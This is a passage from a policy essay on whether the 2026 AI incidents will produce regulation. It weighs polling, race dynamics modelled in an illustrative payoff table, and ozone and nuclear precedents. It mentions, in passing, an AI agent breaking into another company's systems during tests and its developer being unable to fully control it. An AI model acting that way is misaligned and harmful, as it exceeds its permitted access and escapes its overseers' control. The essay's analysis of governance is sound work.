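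Preparing rules early helps only if they cover the kind of event that happens. The Commission could act within months because the law already existed, but it is less clear whether the law applies, since it exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some legal experts doubt it.

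Five months after the July disclosures, the main results are a voluntary accord, several bills that have not passed and an investigation that may soon begin. Governments adopted two nuclear conventions within five months of Chernobyl. But the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the paper on the ozone hole, so it is too early to conclude that the incidents have failed to produce rules.

### What the public already thinks

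Opinion polls suggest that Americans did not need much more persuading. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

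Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful for judging the effect of the incidents because it includes an earlier figure. The share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. The incidents may have caused some of that increase, but much else happened in AI during those ten months. Most people who wanted more regulation in October probably already wanted it before the summer.

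People can want rules on AI without voting against politicians who fail to pass them. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. In Labow's figures, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest split almost evenly between the two. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry.

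Voters also seem less worried about China than their president is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the September survey said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Public indifference to the danger was therefore not the obstacle to American rules in 2026, and a further shock would have to persuade leaders more than voters.

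### Why evidence of danger can speed up a race

The biggest difference from ozone is that a shock involving AI can also show leaders how useful the technology is. The discovery in 1985 that CFCs might be destroying ozone over Antarctica gave governments no new reason to want CFCs. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, governments that fear being attacked, or want to attack others, will notice both that its developer cannot fully control it and that it is good at breaking into systems.

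OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave two reasons for taking more care: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that a coming model might reach the "critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety rules. A foreign intelligence agency could read the same statement as a reason to hurry.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could cancel the effect of a warning. Suppose a government has an even chance of winning a race to advanced AI, and winning is worth V. A disaster has probability d and would mean a loss of 100 for the government. Racing is then worth 0.5V − 100d. A joint limit that both sides obey is assumed to be worth zero.

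| What the government believes | V | d | Value of racing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the incident | 20 | 5% | 5 |
| AI is more dangerous than it thought | 20 | 15% | −5 |
| AI is more dangerous and more powerful | 40 | 15% | 5 |

If the government learns only about the danger, it should prefer the joint limit. If it also decides that the prize is twice as large, it should keep racing, even though it now thinks a disaster is three times as likely. With CFCs, the size of the prize did not change.

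Trump's remarks in September fit this worry but are weak evidence for it. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. But Condon notes that Trump also believes the fears about AI are overblown, and someone who doubts the danger would refuse to slow down whether or not the incidents had made AI look more valuable.

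*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Scholars in this field mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, but some find that it involves the same pressures as an arms race. In one model Hatz describes, closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, and spending on safety can even raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

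### When shared danger helps

A good reply to this argument is that the race is already under way, and American and Chinese leaders have known for years that AI could be powerful. They would therefore learn little about the prize from another frightening incident, and more about the danger. In the table, V would barely change while d rose. The incident would also come when the public already wants more regulation and company leaders have called for a slower pace.

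Rivals have also cooperated because they feared the same thing. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following June, they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests.

The earlier history of the atomic bomb is less encouraging. Hatz describes 1944 to 1951 as a short period when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the United Nations, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, at least partly because it expected the plan to preserve the American lead. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb. By one account in Hatz's review, it became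 possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other.

This history suggests that shared danger best helps countries reach a deal when the deal would not lock in one side's advantage. When American officials say they are far ahead of China, they give China a reason to see a limit at today's level as unfair. Narrower steps are easier to agree on. Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers in the same week that he ruled out slowing AI development.

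Much also depends on how leaders understand the loss of control. Both sides have a reason to hold back if they think an uncontrolled agent could harm the country that built it as easily as any other. But if they think it is an engineering fault that the more careful side will fix first, they have a reason to hurry.

### False alarms, hurried rules and late shocks

A false alarm about AI could do more damage than NASA's mistaken 1992 warning of an Arctic ozone hole, which did little harm because CFCs had to be phased out anyway. Outsiders often struggle to tell whether an AI agent acted on its own, followed a bad instruction, or served as a tool for a human hacker. If a famous case of a "rogue AI" turned out to be an ordinary crime, opponents of regulation would cite it for years, much as opponents of CFC controls cited the falling estimates of ozone loss in the early 1980s.

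Rules written in a hurry tend to fit the last incident. The power to switch off a dangerous model helps if the model runs on its developer's computers and somebody has noticed the problem, but it would not stop copies that people had already downloaded. Hurried rules can also be too strict. After Three Mile Island, American regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. High building costs were a major reason, but so were stricter rules and public fear, even though the accident had released very little radiation.

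A different risk is that a weak response can use up the attention that produced it. The American ban on CFC sprays did this in 1978. The White House accord could do the same if people think the arrival of auditors means the problem has been dealt with. But it could also increase attention if the auditors find something alarming and are free to publish it.

Finally, the shock might come too late. People who count on a warning shot assume there will be enough time between the first event serious enough to move governments and the first one that nobody can undo. Governments had that time with the ozone hole, because the layer could still recover over several decades once emissions fell. Nobody knows how long the equivalent period would be for AI, or whether there would be one. If limits on AI took as long to agree after the disclosures of July 2026 as the Montreal Protocol took after the Halley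 Bay paper, governments would agree on them in November 2028. At the pace METR measured this autumn, the tasks that AI models can complete would by then be about 220 times as long.
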